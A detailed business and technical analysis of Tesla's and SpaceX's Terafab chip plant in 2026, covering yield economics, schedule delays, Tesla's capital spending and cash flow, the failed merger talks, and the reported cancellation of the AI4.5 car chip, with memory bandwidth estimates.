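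Even with the right machines, a new fab at first has a low yield, the share of its chips that work. In the simplest model, the yield is e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area in square centimeters and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimeter. An experienced foundry might have 0.1 fatal defects per square centimeter on a mature process, and a newcomer 0.5. For a chip of 4 square centimeters, the yield would be 67% at the experienced foundry and 14% at the newcomer.

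Yield affects whether Tesla and SpaceX would save money by keeping the foundry's profit, which Jon Peddie Research lists among the main economic arguments for Terafab. Suppose a wafer holds 150 such chips and a foundry charges $20,000 for it. At a 67% yield, the buyer gets about 100 working chips for $200 each. TSMC keeps about 60% of its revenue after production costs, so the same wafer might cost Terafab $8,000 to make if its costs matched TSMC's. At a 14% yield, Terafab would get about 20 working chips, at about $400 each. It would need a yield of about 27% to match the foundry's price, and in practice more, because its other costs would also start out higher.

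Engineers raise the yield by finding the cause of each kind of defect among hundreds of process steps, then changing a step and waiting weeks or months for the next wafers. Musk's first goal in Austin is therefore only a test chip made of SRAM, the fast memory that sits on processors. Chipmakers often begin with SRAM because it repeats one small circuit many times, which makes faults easy to locate. A working SRAM chip would show that the basic steps function, but not that Terafab could make processors at an acceptable yield.

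### The schedule and its delays

| Date | Austin research plant | Grimes County complex |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Small batches of AI5 from late 2026 or early 2027 | First AI6 and D3 chips by late 2027, volume production in 2028 |
| October 2026 | SRAM test chip in May or June 2027 | Volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028 |
| December 2026 | First EUV machine due in early 2027 instead of December | Volume production at the end of 2028 |

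The August dates come from Jon Peddie Research and may never have been official. The AI5 date was also implausible because Tesla had designed AI5 for TSMC's and Samsung's manufacturing processes.

Musk called his October dates "very aggressive", said they had "big error bars" and told investors that the companies did not know whether they would meet them. At Tesla's shareholder meeting on December 3, the target was the end of 2028, according to 凤凰网科技's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026). That is up to a quarter later than the third-quarter date most outlets had reported, but within the range he gave in October.

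The delay in Austin is more informative because it concerns work already under way. *Terafab Delays Prompt Tesla To Weigh Intel As Backup Chipmaker* (Prior, 2026) reports that ASML postponed delivery of an EUV machine from December 2026 to early 2027 because the test line was not ready to receive it. On the October call, equipment had seemed to be the obstacle, and Musk said suppliers were hurrying (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*). Six weeks later, the building was delaying the machine's delivery. Tesla would have at most about five months to install the machine and make a test chip with it by June. Tesla could print a simple SRAM chip with older lithography, but would then learn less about 14A.

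Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas, is a good comparison. Samsung announced it in November 2021 at a cost of $17 billion, almost the same as Terafab's first phase, and planned to open it in the second half of 2024. By late 2024, Samsung was planning to spend about $37 billion on an expanded project in Texas. The plant started trial production for Tesla in September 2026, four years and ten months after the announcement. At that pace, the Grimes County plant would start production in mid-2031, almost three years after Musk's target.

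That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Samsung slowed its construction partly because it had too few customers, and Terafab has two from the start. TSMC's first Arizona plant took about three and a half years to go from the start of construction to volume production in late 2024. If SpaceX matched that from August 2026, it would reach volume production in early 2030. However, TSMC was installing a process it already ran in Taiwan, and Terafab cannot do that with 14A.

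As a fallback, Tesla has talked with Intel about having Intel's own fabs make Tesla's chips if Terafab falls too far behind. Designs that Tesla prepares for Intel's 14A process should need fewer changes at Intel's fabs than at TSMC or Samsung, so the license could be useful even if Terafab is years late. The fallback would also depend on Intel having 14A ready.

### Who pays

Tesla and SpaceX have not agreed on how to share the long-term cost. In its S-1, the document it filed in May before selling shares to the public, SpaceX described only a "general framework" with Tesla. Electrek (2026) reported that the companies still had to negotiate each project's capital expenditure, timelines and milestones, and that neither Tesla nor Intel had to stay involved. The investment newsletter capefearadvisors notes in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that SpaceX did not publish the framework's text, so investors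 cannot check what it requires.

For now, each company pays for its own site, as Musk outlined in April. The later announcements fit this arrangement, since SpaceX applied for the tax breaks, received the state grant and owns the Grimes County site. SpaceX listed "manufacturing our own GPUs" among its capital expenditures in the S-1, according to The Standard's *SpaceX targets in house GPUs as it warns investors of chip supply*. Kachru wrote in *Elon Musk's Vision* (2026) that Tesla and SpaceX were investing the $16.8 billion together, but the governor's office named only SpaceX as the builder.

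None of the $16.8 billion should therefore count toward Tesla's own capital expenditure for 2026. The EUV machine's delay may also have moved some of the Austin plant's cost into 2027, because buyers usually pay much of the price around delivery.

The later phases could cost Tesla far more. In October, Musk said Terafab could eventually cost more than $100 billion and that the companies were still discussing how to divide it, according to 中财网's *马斯克AI芯片计划遇阻 特斯拉或让英特尔代工* (2026). Half of $100 billion would be more than all the cash and short-term investments Tesla held in March. An equal split would be hard to justify by the chips each company needs, since SpaceX's satellites account for most of the terawatt. SpaceX employees told local meetings that the plant would make chips for internet satellites and data centers in space, Leinfelder reported. If the two companies merged, as Musk wanted,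 they would no longer have to divide the cost, but Tesla's shareholders would then share in all of it.

### The argument over making chips

Musk expects Tesla to hit "a wall" if it relies on other chipmakers. He also said on the April earnings call that he has ideas for "radically better" AI chips and thinks his engineers could try them more easily in their own research fab, according to IndustryWeek. He admitted that these ideas were a long shot. One is to combine processing and memory on one chip, which could relieve the bandwidth problem that has affected every generation of Tesla's hardware. Foundries are reluctant to change their processes for one customer's experiment, so these experiments are a good argument for the research plant, but they don't require a factory of 100 million square feet.

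Critics of the larger plan point to its cost and duration. When Intel joined in April, Electrek (2026) wrote that a real Tesla fab would take a decade, more than $50 billion and an entirely new engineering organization. It expected Terafab to effectively become an expansion of Intel's foundry business, with Musk's companies as the main customers, and thought this was probably the right decision. SpaceX has since announced its own plant, and Musk has insisted on running it himself, but the talks about using Intel's fabs suggest that Electrek may be partly right.

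Tesla could instead reserve capacity at existing foundries by promising to buy a set number of wafers or paying in advance. Its long-term contract with Samsung is similar. Tesla pays as it receives chips, and an experienced manufacturer builds the fab and develops the process. The first phase of Terafab costs about as much as that entire contract. If SpaceX spreads the $16.8 billion over five years, a common period for chip equipment, the plant will cost it about $3.4 billion a year even when idle.

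Reserving capacity works only if a foundry is willing to build enough of it. TSMC and Samsung have to decide years ahead whether Musk will need chips for millions of robots and a fleet of orbiting data centers, and his record on timing gives them reason to be careful. With his own fab, Musk can act on his own forecast. But if the supply of EUV machines is the limit, a new fab won't increase it in the short term, and Terafab would get its chips mainly by outbidding other chipmakers, including Tesla's own suppliers, for those machines.

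SpaceX does not expect Terafab to replace those suppliers. It wrote in the S-1 that it would continue to buy "a significant portion" of its computing hardware from other companies, as Tom's Hardware reported.

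## July to December 2026: what Tesla spent, and the cut to $20 billion

### Spending by quarter

Tesla's capital expenditure was $13.01 billion in the first nine months of 2026. That was more than in any full year from 2023 to 2025, but only about half of the $25 billion it had forecast in April.

| 2026, in billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
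| Capital expenditure | 2.49 | 5.79 | 4.73 | 13.01 |
| Cash from operations | 3.94 | 4.70 | 6.26 | 14.90 |
| Free cash flow | 1.44 | −1.09 | 1.53 | 1.88 |
| Research and development expenses | 1.95 | 2.37 | 2.76 | 7.08 |
| Cash and short-term investments at the end | 44.7 | 43.5 | 45.4 | |

Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) gives the figures for the first two quarters. The third-quarter figures come from 苏 and from Lambert's *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B* (2026).

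Tesla spent a record $5.79 billion in the second quarter, up from its previous high of $3.5 billion in the third quarter of 2024. It did not break this down by project, but AI computers probably took a large share, since Tesla more than doubled its computing capacity in Texas in the first half of the year. It was also installing the Optimus line in Fremont, building a second robot factory in Texas and buying equipment for the Austin chip plant. Processors often arrive in large batches, so spending can be much higher in a quarter when Tesla fills a data center than in the next one.

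### The July results

On July 22, Taneja repeated the forecast of more than $25 billion, and Musk called 2026 "a massive capex year" that would bring the best returns on capital spending "that we've ever seen", according to S&P Global's *Tesla shares slide as multibillion-dollar capex surge commences* (2026). Tesla had spent $8.3 billion by then, so to reach $25 billion it needed to spend another $16.7 billion in six months. That is about $8.4 billion a quarter, 44% more than the quarterly record it had just set.

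Taneja also said that Tesla was arranging credit that would let it borrow up to $30 billion to speed up its investments. Tesla had $9.1 billion of debt at the end of June, so borrowing the full amount would have more than quadrupled its debt.

Revenue rose 26% from a year earlier to $28.2 billion, but operating profit fell 57% to $398 million, or 1.4% of revenue. Tesla blamed the decline partly on its AI projects and other research, employee share awards, lower car prices, less income from regulatory credits and a battery supplier's faulty cells. Net profit was $1.1 billion, higher than operating profit because the SpaceX shares that Tesla had acquired through its $2 billion investment in xAI had gained $1.0 billion in value. Tesla had not sold the shares, so the gain brought in no cash.

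Tesla's shares fell more than 13% the next morning. Adjusted earnings, which leave out the SpaceX gain, were 38% below analysts' forecasts. That is a more likely reason for the drop than Tesla's spending, which was lower than the $6.4 billion analysts had expected for the quarter.

### The October forecast

Tesla lowered the forecast on October 21 in its third-quarter 10-Q. It now expected capital expenditure "to be in excess of $20 billion in 2026", as Lambert quoted it. Tesla did not mention the change in that day's shareholder letter, but Reuters reported it that evening.

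Tesla did not say what it would spend less on, according to *Tesla cuts spending before potential SpaceX deal* (2026), a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg. In its 10-Q, Tesla attributed the spending to its "SI initiatives", a new label for what earlier filings called AI, and described them about as broadly as it had in April. Outsiders cannot tell from either source whether Tesla postponed robots, chips, solar equipment or something else.

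Tesla had to cut its forecast because, after nine months, its spending was still $12 billion short of $25 billion. To close that gap in the fourth quarter, it would have had to spend about twice as much as in its record quarter. To reach $20 billion, it needs to spend about $7 billion, which is still more than a fifth above the record. If Tesla only repeats its second quarter, it will finish the year at $18.8 billion and miss the lower forecast too.

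### Equipment Tesla had not yet paid for

Tesla reports capital expenditure when it pays, which can be months after the equipment arrives. If a supplier delivers a $100 million machine in September and Tesla pays in November, Tesla lists the machine as an asset and the unpaid bill as a liability at the end of September. It reports the $100 million as capital expenditure in the fourth quarter.

At the end of September, Tesla owed $3.67 billion for equipment and construction, Lambert found in the 10-Q. It had owed $2.63 billion at the end of June and $1.63 billion a year earlier. The amount owed rose by $1.04 billion in the third quarter, so Tesla took on about $5.77 billion of equipment and construction while paying $4.73 billion. The $5.77 billion is almost exactly what it paid in the record second quarter. The comparison is a little unfair because the second-quarter figure lacks the same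 adjustment, but it makes the apparent third-quarter slowdown much less convincing.

The unpaid bills also make $7 billion in the fourth quarter more plausible. If Tesla pays all $3.67 billion by the end of December, those payments will make up more than half of that amount. But Tesla will also receive new equipment in those months and leave some of it unpaid at the end of the year. Its spending for the year could therefore be above or below $20 billion depending on when it pays its suppliers, even if the pace of building doesn't change.

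### Where the free cash flow came from

Analysts had expected Tesla's free cash flow to be negative $4.92 billion in the third quarter. It was positive $1.53 billion, a difference of $6.45 billion.

Lower capital expenditure explains less than half of the difference between Tesla's cash flow and analysts' forecasts. Analysts had expected Tesla to spend $7.5 billion and it spent $4.73 billion, which accounts for $2.8 billion of the difference. The other $3.7 billion must have come from operations. This split is approximate because the forecasts are averages and not every analyst forecasts both numbers. KSL's *Tesla posts surprise positive cash flow on lower-than-expected AI spending* quotes Thomas Monteiro, an analyst at Investing.com, who said the surprise came "from spending billions less than planned" rather than from stronger profits. He was right about profits, since Tesla earned only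 about $0.8 billion.

Much of the extra cash from operations came from changes in working capital, which is roughly the value of a company's unsold goods and unpaid customer bills minus what it owes suppliers. These changes added $2.59 billion in the third quarter, compared with $1.4 billion in the second and $0.4 billion in the first. One cause was that Tesla delivered 22,000 more cars than it built, and its stock fell from 15 to 11 days of sales. Selling those cars from stock would have freed about $0.8 billion, based on Tesla's average production cost of about $36,000 per car in the second quarter.

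Tesla can't repeat this indefinitely, because it can sell each car in its stock only once. In the first quarter, its stock grew and absorbed $2.3 billion of cash. Without the gain from working capital, free cash flow in the third quarter would have been about −$1.1 billion. If Tesla had also kept its unpaid equipment bills at the June level, the figure would have been about −$2.1 billion. That is still much better than analysts expected, so timing explains why free cash flow was positive, but only part of why it beat expectations.

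Taneja warned in April that free cash flow would be negative for the rest of the year, and it may still be negative for those nine months as a whole. If Tesla spends $7 billion in the fourth quarter and its operations bring in $4.7 billion, the average of the previous four quarters, free cash flow for the last nine months of 2026 will be about −$1.9 billion. The April plan implied a shortfall of about $10 billion over the same period.

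### What Musk and Taneja said in October

On the October 21 earnings call, Musk again named robotaxis, Optimus and Terafab as Tesla's main sources of long-term growth, according to 东方财富网's *特斯拉财报会* (2026), and Taneja confirmed the equipment orders for the Austin chip plant. Musk did not present the lower forecast as a change of direction.

Musk was unusually cautious about Optimus. He said the robot still had problems with its supply chain, training data and hand design, and that Tesla might not solve them until the end of 2027. 凤凰网's *路透社：特斯拉AI转型承压，2026全年支出目标降幅约20%* (2026) reported that customers would then wait about another year. That would put the first deliveries around the end of 2028. In April, Tesla had planned to start the Fremont line in late July or August 2026. Tesla always planned to keep the first robots in-house to collect training data, but it has much less reason to hurry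 toward making a million robots a year if it cannot sell them for two years.

### Why the forecast fell

Delays are the most obvious explanation. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla drops as spending pullback clouds AI, robotics ambitions* (2026), J.P. Morgan analysts led by Rajat Gupta wrote that spending later saves Tesla cash for now but suggests that projects important to its long-term growth are running late. Musk's comments on Optimus support this reading, as does the delay of the Austin chip plant's first EUV machine into 2027, although that news came out only in December.

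Unpaid bills rose by $1.04 billion, so late payment can explain only about a fifth of the $5 billion that Tesla cut from its forecast. It probably explains less, because Tesla presumably knew in April that it would owe its suppliers some money at the end of the year.

There is also good evidence that the April forecast was too high from the start. It required Tesla to spend an average of $7.5 billion a quarter, when the company had never spent more than $3.5 billion in one. By July, Tesla had spent less than analysts expected for eight quarters in a row, according to S&P Global, and the third quarter was the ninth. Analysts base their estimates largely on what a company tells them, so this run suggests that Tesla regularly overestimates how fast it can build. Tesla had more than $43 billion throughout, so a lack of money was not what limited its spending. Musk said in July that his teams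 were already spending about "as fast as we can", according to De Lombaerde's *CFO* (2026).

The January forecast of more than $20 billion has held up much better than April's. Tesla's October cut exactly reversed the April increase. In April, Tesla had just begun ordering equipment for the research chip plant and for solar manufacturing, so those projects may be the ones that slipped. But both forecasts are round minimum figures, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

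The least convincing explanation is that Tesla was saving cash before a merger with SpaceX. Musk had confirmed the merger talks only a day before Tesla cut the forecast, and a company with more cash is worth more to a buyer. But the $5 billion cut was only about 0.3% of Tesla's value of about $1.5 trillion. Monteiro pointed out that SpaceX was preparing to invest up to $40 billion in a single quarter, and at that rate $5 billion would last 11 days. Tesla also kept increasing other spending that a company trying to save cash would probably have restrained. Its research and development expenses, which include the cost of designing AI chips, rose 69% from a year earlier in the third quarter.

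Most likely, then, Tesla set a forecast in April that it could meet only if nearly every project ran on time, and several did not. Without a breakdown by project, it is impossible to say how much of the $5 billion Tesla has postponed and how much it has dropped.

### How investors read the cut

Investors seemed to dislike the lower spending as much as they had the higher spending in April. Tesla's shares first rose about 2% in after-hours trading on October 21 because of the positive cash flow, then fell about 2%. They were down 5% before the market opened the next morning.

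Ryan Lee of Direxion, which offers funds tied to Tesla's shares, said lower capital expenditure suggested "less of an 'all-in' approach to the AI arms race" than he would expect from Musk. He thought Tesla should have been spending the cash on AI. Monteiro thought the results strengthened the financial case for a merger, because the cash would be valuable to a combined company that needed a lot of money.

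J.P. Morgan's interpretation fits the facts better than Lee's. Tesla was still spending twice as much as a year earlier, and its unpaid bills were growing, which would be odd if it had lost interest in AI. But a delay can hurt shareholders even if Tesla eventually builds everything it planned. BNN Bloomberg reported that Tesla's shares cost 188 times its expected annual earnings, compared with less than 7 times for Ford and General Motors. Most of that price reflects the profits investors expect from robots and robotaxis, and those profits are worth less today if they arrive a year later.

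### The end of the merger talks

In July, when an analyst asked about a merger, Musk said only that there was "more and more overlap" between Tesla and SpaceX, especially because of Terafab. On SpaceX's October 20 earnings call, he said a merger would be a good idea and that both companies had formed special committees to discuss it. According to Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX, Tesla end merger talks after price disagreements*, he named AI software, chip design and Terafab as areas where the companies could gain from working together. Musk did not take part in the negotiations because he had interests on both sides.

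The talks ended on December 7, 2026. Tesla told the SEC that the committees could not agree on terms, including the valuation. It dissolved its committee and dismissed its advisers, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla, SpaceX End Merger Talks After Failing to Agree on Terms* (2026). Tesla's shares fell nearly 12%, according to Stumpf's *Tesla And SpaceX Aren't Merging After All*.

The companies had discussed paying Tesla's shareholders 10% to 30% more than the market price, according to CNBC's sources. On Tesla's market value of $1.48 trillion on October 20, that premium would have been worth roughly $150 billion to $440 billion. *Talks Fall Apart to Merge Tesla and SpaceX* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Dan Ives, by now at Yorkville Ives, thought SpaceX would have had to value Tesla at more than $475 a share. An extra $5 billion in cash comes to little more than $1 per share, so it could hardly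 have closed a gap of that size. This is another reason to doubt that Tesla cut its spending for the sake of the merger.

The investment bank William Blair suggested that the companies may also have expected regulators to block a merger, partly because of SpaceX's defense contracts and Tesla's business in China. Ives and Jon McNeill, a former Tesla executive, said the companies could still merge later. For now, Tesla must pay for its factories without SpaceX's money, but it doesn't have to help fund SpaceX's much larger investments. The two companies still have to negotiate who will pay for the later phases of Terafab.

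### Spending in 2027

Tesla does not appear to have published a figure for 2027. In July, Taneja said capital expenditure would "grow for the next two or three years", citing the robotaxi fleet, Optimus, the chip plant, solar manufacturing and AI computing, according to CFO Dive. J.P. Morgan took management's October comments to mean that spending would increase in both 2027 and 2028.

When Taneja spoke in July, growth in 2027 meant spending more than $25 billion. If Tesla spends $20 billion in 2026, spending $21 billion the next year would count as growth. The increase could also be much larger, because Tesla still has to pay for anything it postponed. If it had planned to spend $25 billion in 2027 and adds $5 billion postponed from 2026, the total would be $30 billion.

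Tesla could afford to spend $30 billion a year for about four years. Its operations generated $18.7 billion in the 12 months to September, which would leave a gap of about $11 billion a year. Its $45.4 billion of cash and short-term investments would cover that gap for four years without borrowing, if it contributed nothing to the later phases of Terafab. Tesla has had more trouble finishing factories than funding them, and a larger budget for 2027 would not fix that.

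## November and December 2026: the next chip for Tesla's cars is reported cancelled

### How AI5 became a robot chip

Tesla first presented AI5 as a car computer. Early coverage, such as Not Tesla App's *Tesla Officially Announces FSD Hardware 5.0*, called it Hardware 5, continuing the numbering from Hardware 4 in Tesla's cars. In November 2025, Tesla still listed cars first among the chip's uses, as quoted by EVWire: "vehicles, robotics, training & data centers".

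On April 22, 2026, a week after the tape-out, Musk put robots and data centers ahead of cars for AI5. *Tesla Q1 Earnings*, a post on an investors' forum, quotes him as saying on the earnings call that it would make sense to switch the cars to AI5 "at some point", but that there was "not a pressing issue to do so".

Around November 22, Musk seemed to rule out AI5 for cars altogether. The owner of an AI3 car asked on X whether to wait for a car with AI5, and Musk replied, "It's going to Optimus. Cars will remain at AI4." He added that AI4 was enough for "superhuman driving" (Faisal, 2026, *Tesla Scraps AI4.5 Self-Driving Chip as Memory Squeeze Bites*).

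At the shareholder meeting on December 3, Musk brought cars back into the plan for AI5. He said Tesla would gradually move them to the chip in a few years because AI4's manufacturing process is fairly old, according to *马斯克：特斯拉AI4芯片潜力还没榨干，AI5先给Optimus人形机器人用* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. AI6 and AI7 might follow. Tesla has therefore postponed AI5 for cars, originally planned for the second half of 2025, to the end of the decade or close to it.

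Musk's stated reason since April has been that AI4 can already drive better than people. Electrek's *Tesla announces HW4 Plus with doubled memory* (2026) suggested another motive, that he does not want customers to put off buying a car until AI5 arrives. Both may be true. AI5 was running late, and calling it essential would give customers a good reason not to buy a car with AI4.

### AI4.5, a small upgrade

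On the April call, Musk also announced an improved AI4, which he called "AI4.1 or AI4 Plus". Its memory would double from 16 to 32 GB per chip, giving the two-chip computer 64 GB. Computing speed and memory bandwidth would each rise by about 10%. He expected production around the middle of 2027, once Samsung had finished the modifications.

Tesla later called this chip AI4.5, a name already in use. In January, Electrek had reported that Tesla was shipping Model Y cars from Fremont with a computer labeled AI4.5, which apparently had three chips instead of two. In August, Electrek wrote that Tesla was "rolling out" AI4.5 with about twice the memory, which seems to treat the two products as one. The reported cancellation concerns the planned chip, not the computer Tesla was already installing.

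On November 22, Musk wrote on X that AI4.5 would be only a small improvement, mainly a switch to a newer memory type, LPDDR5X. He also said Tesla had cut the memory per chip from 32 GB to 24 GB, according to IT之家's *特斯拉AI4.5芯片有望明年推出，马斯克称内存太贵，从32GB降到24GB* (2026). "RAM is super expensive," he wrote, and it was "hard to use 32GB anyway, given memory bandwidth constraints".

The cut would save 16 GB of memory per car. If it cost $10 per gigabyte, the saving would be $160 per car, or $240 million a year for 1.5 million cars.

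### The report of the cancellation

On December 2, The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* cited two people familiar with the matter who said Musk had decided to abandon AI4.5. In Faisal's account of the report, Tesla had switched the chip to LPDDR5X memory to save energy, but the chip then could not move data fast enough, and Musk decided the project was not worth saving.

Tesla does not appear to have confirmed or denied the reported cancellation. It did not immediately respond to requests for comment, and its Chinese branch did not answer National Business Daily. Many outlets carried the story, but they all relied on The Information, so the only evidence is still the account of two unnamed people. Three days after the shareholder meeting, IT之家 still treated the report as unconfirmed, writing "if" it was true.

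The story is plausible, because Musk had mentioned the bandwidth problem himself ten days earlier, and at the meeting he named AI5 as the chip that cars would move to. The timing is a little odd, because his November posts described AI4.5 as if Tesla still intended to build it. Either he changed his mind within days or he already had doubts when he wrote them.

IT之家's *消息称因内存带宽问题，特斯拉取消AI4.5车载AI芯片* (2026) suggested that the cut to 24 GB had failed to solve the memory bandwidth problem. A smaller memory costs less, but it could not have solved this problem because the chip doesn't read it any faster.

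### Graphics memory and phone memory

AI4 uses GDDR6, a graphics memory that sends data very fast over each line but comes in small packages, commonly 2 GB at most. Tesla would need 16 packages to give each chip 32 GB, or 32 packages for the whole computer. LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, comes in much larger packages, which makes it an obvious choice for a computer with twice the memory.

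But each LPDDR line carries data more slowly. Patel and Kostovic's estimate of 224 GB/s for AI4 corresponds to 128 lines that each carry 14 billion bits a second. A line of common LPDDR5X carries about 8.5 billion. With 128 of those lines, AI4.5's bandwidth would have been about 137 GB/s, 39% less than AI4's. Tesla would have needed about 230 lines to reach the promised 10% increase. Each extra line requires circuits at the edge of the chip and wiring on the board, so Samsung would have had to change much more than the type of memory.

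Tesla does not appear to have published AI4.5's bandwidth, so this is only a likely explanation. Low-power memory can work in a car computer, as it does in Nvidia's Orin and Thor, which have bandwidths of about 205 and 273 GB/s. But Nvidia designed those chips for low-power memory, while Tesla was modifying a chip designed for GDDR6.

Bandwidth limits a driving model because the chip has to fetch the model's weights again for each new set of camera images, while a data center can fetch a weight once and use it for many customers' requests.

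A model with 10 GB of weights that the car runs 30 times a second would need 300 GB/s of memory bandwidth for the weights alone. Moving images and intermediate results would add to that.

| Memory | Bandwidth | Times a second it can deliver 10 GB |
|---|---|---|
| AI3, LPDDR4 | 68 GB/s | 7 |
| LPDDR5X with 128 lines | 137 GB/s | 14 |
| AI4, GDDR6, lower estimate | 224 GB/s | 22 |
| LPDDR5X with 256 lines | 273 GB/s | 27 |
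| AI4, GDDR6, higher estimate | 384 GB/s | 38 |

The same arithmetic supports Musk's remark about 32 GB. With 10% more bandwidth than AI4, AI4.5 could have read only 8 to 14 GB per run at 30 runs a second. Tesla could have used the rest of the memory only for data the car needs less often.

The switch would have saved little energy for a car. If GDDR6 uses 7 picojoules per bit and LPDDR5X uses 4, reading 224 GB/s takes about 13 watts with GDDR6 and 7 watts with LPDDR5X. An electric car on a highway draws around 15,000 watts. Tesla would also have had to compete for its cars' memory with companies that build AI servers, as it already does for Optimus.

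### What Tesla could put in its cars

Tesla is considering whether to adapt AI5 or AI6 for cars or to develop a simpler version that uses less power, according to 快科技's *特斯拉自研芯片受阻？已砍掉车载AI4.5芯片项目 或影响FSD迭代进度* (2026). Its cars will keep AI4 until the company chooses a chip.

| Option | Safety | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on AI4 | Existing computer; larger models have to fit its limits | Same as today | No new design, but memory and storage prices have doubled the chip's cost |
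| Adapt AI5 or AI6 | New tests and safeguards for use in cars | At least 500 watts for two AI5 chips | Up to 192 GB of memory with two AI5 chips, compared with 32 GB now |
| Low-power version | New tests and safeguards | Low enough to preserve range | Another chip to design and tape out, but cheaper per car |

Musk said on December 3 that AI5 has five times the computing power of the two AI4 chips in a car today. IT之家 puts those two chips at about 500 TOPS together, roughly double Patel and Kostovic's estimate. Using IT之家's figure, AI5 would reach about 2,500 TOPS, which matches what Wccftech expected.

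The power draw is a bigger problem. A car that uses 250 watt-hours per mile draws 7,500 watts at 30 miles per hour. Two AI5 chips would reduce its range by about 6% at their minimum of 250 watts each, and by about 18% at their maximum of 800 watts each. At 60 miles per hour, the loss would be roughly half as large. These estimates don't include the power saved by removing AI4. The lost range matters most for robotaxis, which drive slowly in cities for much of the day and earn nothing while charging.

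Tesla could use a single AI5 to save power and memory, but then the car would have no second chip to check the first one's plans or take over if it failed. A cheaper backup might be able to bring the car to a safe stop. Tesla would have to show that the backup could do this reliably, and that AI5 can survive years of heat, cold and vibration that chips in data centers never face.

A low-power version would probably suit cars best, but it would take the longest. If Tesla spent a year on the design and then needed the usual 12 to 18 months from tape-out to volume production, the chip would be ready between December 2028 and mid-2029, which would fit Musk's "few years".

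Power and cost seem to explain the decision to keep AI5 chips out of cars better than a chip shortage does. Tesla plans volume production in the second quarter of 2027, but Musk said in October that Optimus might not be ready for customers until about the end of 2028. Until then, Tesla's own robots are unlikely to need nearly as many chips as its cars would, although data centers could take the surplus.

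### Whether AI4 is enough

Musk's best evidence is the improvement in how FSD runs on AI4. He said at the shareholder meeting that it was about ten times as efficient as at the start of 2025. He had often thought the chip had reached its limit, he said, but each time the team doubled its performance again. He attributed the gains to training, because a model trained with more computing power can do the same work more efficiently in the car. He was "very confident" that AI4 could become ten times as safe as a human driver, and he hoped it would eventually be a hundred times as safe.

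FSD version 15, which Tesla released in the United States on November 21, supports his point about efficiency. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said its model has about 10 billion weights, up from about 1 billion, according to IT之家's *马斯克称特斯拉FSD v15实景视图仅动用AI4芯片一个TRIP加速器一半算力* (2026). The model still runs on AI4, with room for a new feature that draws the car's surroundings as live AI video. Musk said the feature uses half of one of AI4's accelerators.

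At one byte per weight, version 15 would take up 10 GB, like the model in the example above, and running it 30 times a second would need more bandwidth than the lower estimate for AI4. Tesla may store the weights in fewer bits or run parts of the model less often, or AI4 may have more bandwidth than that estimate.

AI4 does not have room for another tenfold increase in model size. At half a byte per weight and 30 runs a second, its bandwidth would allow about 15 to 26 billion weights, or 1.5 to 2.6 times as many as version 15 has. A model with 100 billion weights would need 50 GB of memory, but each AI4 chip has 16 GB. That model would not have fit on AI4.5 either, so the reported cancellation affects Tesla's cars less than the headlines suggested. The limit matters only if safe driving without supervision needs a much larger model, and nobody knows yet whether it does.

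Tesla's early safety figures for version 15 are favorable but limited. Elluswamy said on the July earnings call that robotaxis with an early version had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and without a major accident. US drivers have roughly one reported injury crash per million miles, so an average driver would have about a two-in-three chance of covering 380,000 miles without one. 刘 reported that Tesla also said version 15 handles safety-critical situations 25 times better, but outsiders can't test that number without a definition. No independent results for version 15 appear to have been published by early December.

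The whole robotaxi fleet has a stronger record. Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reported that the fleet had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles and that Musk knew of "zero injuries", but noted that the figures were unaudited. Average drivers would have had about ten injury crashes over that distance. If the roads were comparable, zero injuries would be good evidence that the robotaxis are at least three times as safe. Tesla would need about 30 million miles without an injury to support Musk's factor of ten.

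The roads may not be comparable, however, because Tesla chooses where its robotaxis drive. According to 财闻's *特斯拉股东大会：马斯克谈人形机器人、辅助驾驶、产能扩张* (2026), Tesla's published safety report covers only January 22 to October 18 and says the service caused no injuries in that time. That wording could exclude injuries from crashes that Tesla blamed on other drivers.

Tesla also says that cars using its driver assistance have major crashes at one ninth of the US average rate. Most of those cars have a person watching the road, so the figure measures a human and AI4 working together. The US average also includes older cars with fewer safety features.

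Doubters rely mostly on Tesla's record. Tesla told buyers from 2019 that AI3 cars had all the hardware they needed for full self-driving, and in August 2026 it told a bank that AI4 was enough for version 15 and unsupervised driving. Electrek pointed out that this was the same promise and listed deadlines Musk missed, including a drive across the United States in 2017 and a million robotaxis in 2020. In April, Tesla North's *Tesla FSD v15* (2026) recalled that even version 14.3 was supposed to be "the last big puzzle piece", but Musk was already promising the real breakthrough for version 15.

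In April, Musk guessed that unsupervised FSD would reach customers' own cars "probably in the fourth quarter", according to MarketBeat. Tesla does not appear to have announced that release by the shareholder meeting, four weeks before the quarter's end.

Electrek also asked why Tesla would upgrade AI4 if it was good enough. Musk had partly answered this on the call by saying that AI4 would eventually get so old that a factory would stay open only to make it. A company might well replace aging memory in a chip that works. Tesla's willingness to give up a quarter of the planned memory, and then reportedly the whole chip, also suggests that it did not consider the upgrade essential. But if AI4 turns out to be too weak, Tesla now has no suitable car chip close to production to replace it.

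### What it means for owners of AI3 cars

Owners of AI3 cars also depend on AI4. Those who bought FSD can trade in their car for one with AI4 at a discount, and Tesla also plans to upgrade AI3 cars to AI4, which it had once ruled out. In June, it began sending AI3 cars a reduced "Lite" version of FSD 14, and Electrek has since reported a rise in computer failures that it linked to this software.

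Electrek puts the number of AI3 cars at roughly 4 million, so upgrading them all would cost $4 billion for every $1,000 spent per car. The new computers would need 128 million GB of memory, which Tesla would have to buy at the prices that made it shrink AI4.5. Tesla would spend less if it upgraded only the cars whose owners paid for FSD, some of whom paid as much as $15,000.

An owner who accepts the trade-in takes the risk that Musk is wrong about AI4. Musk did not say at the shareholder meeting whether Tesla would let owners of AI4 cars upgrade to a later chip.
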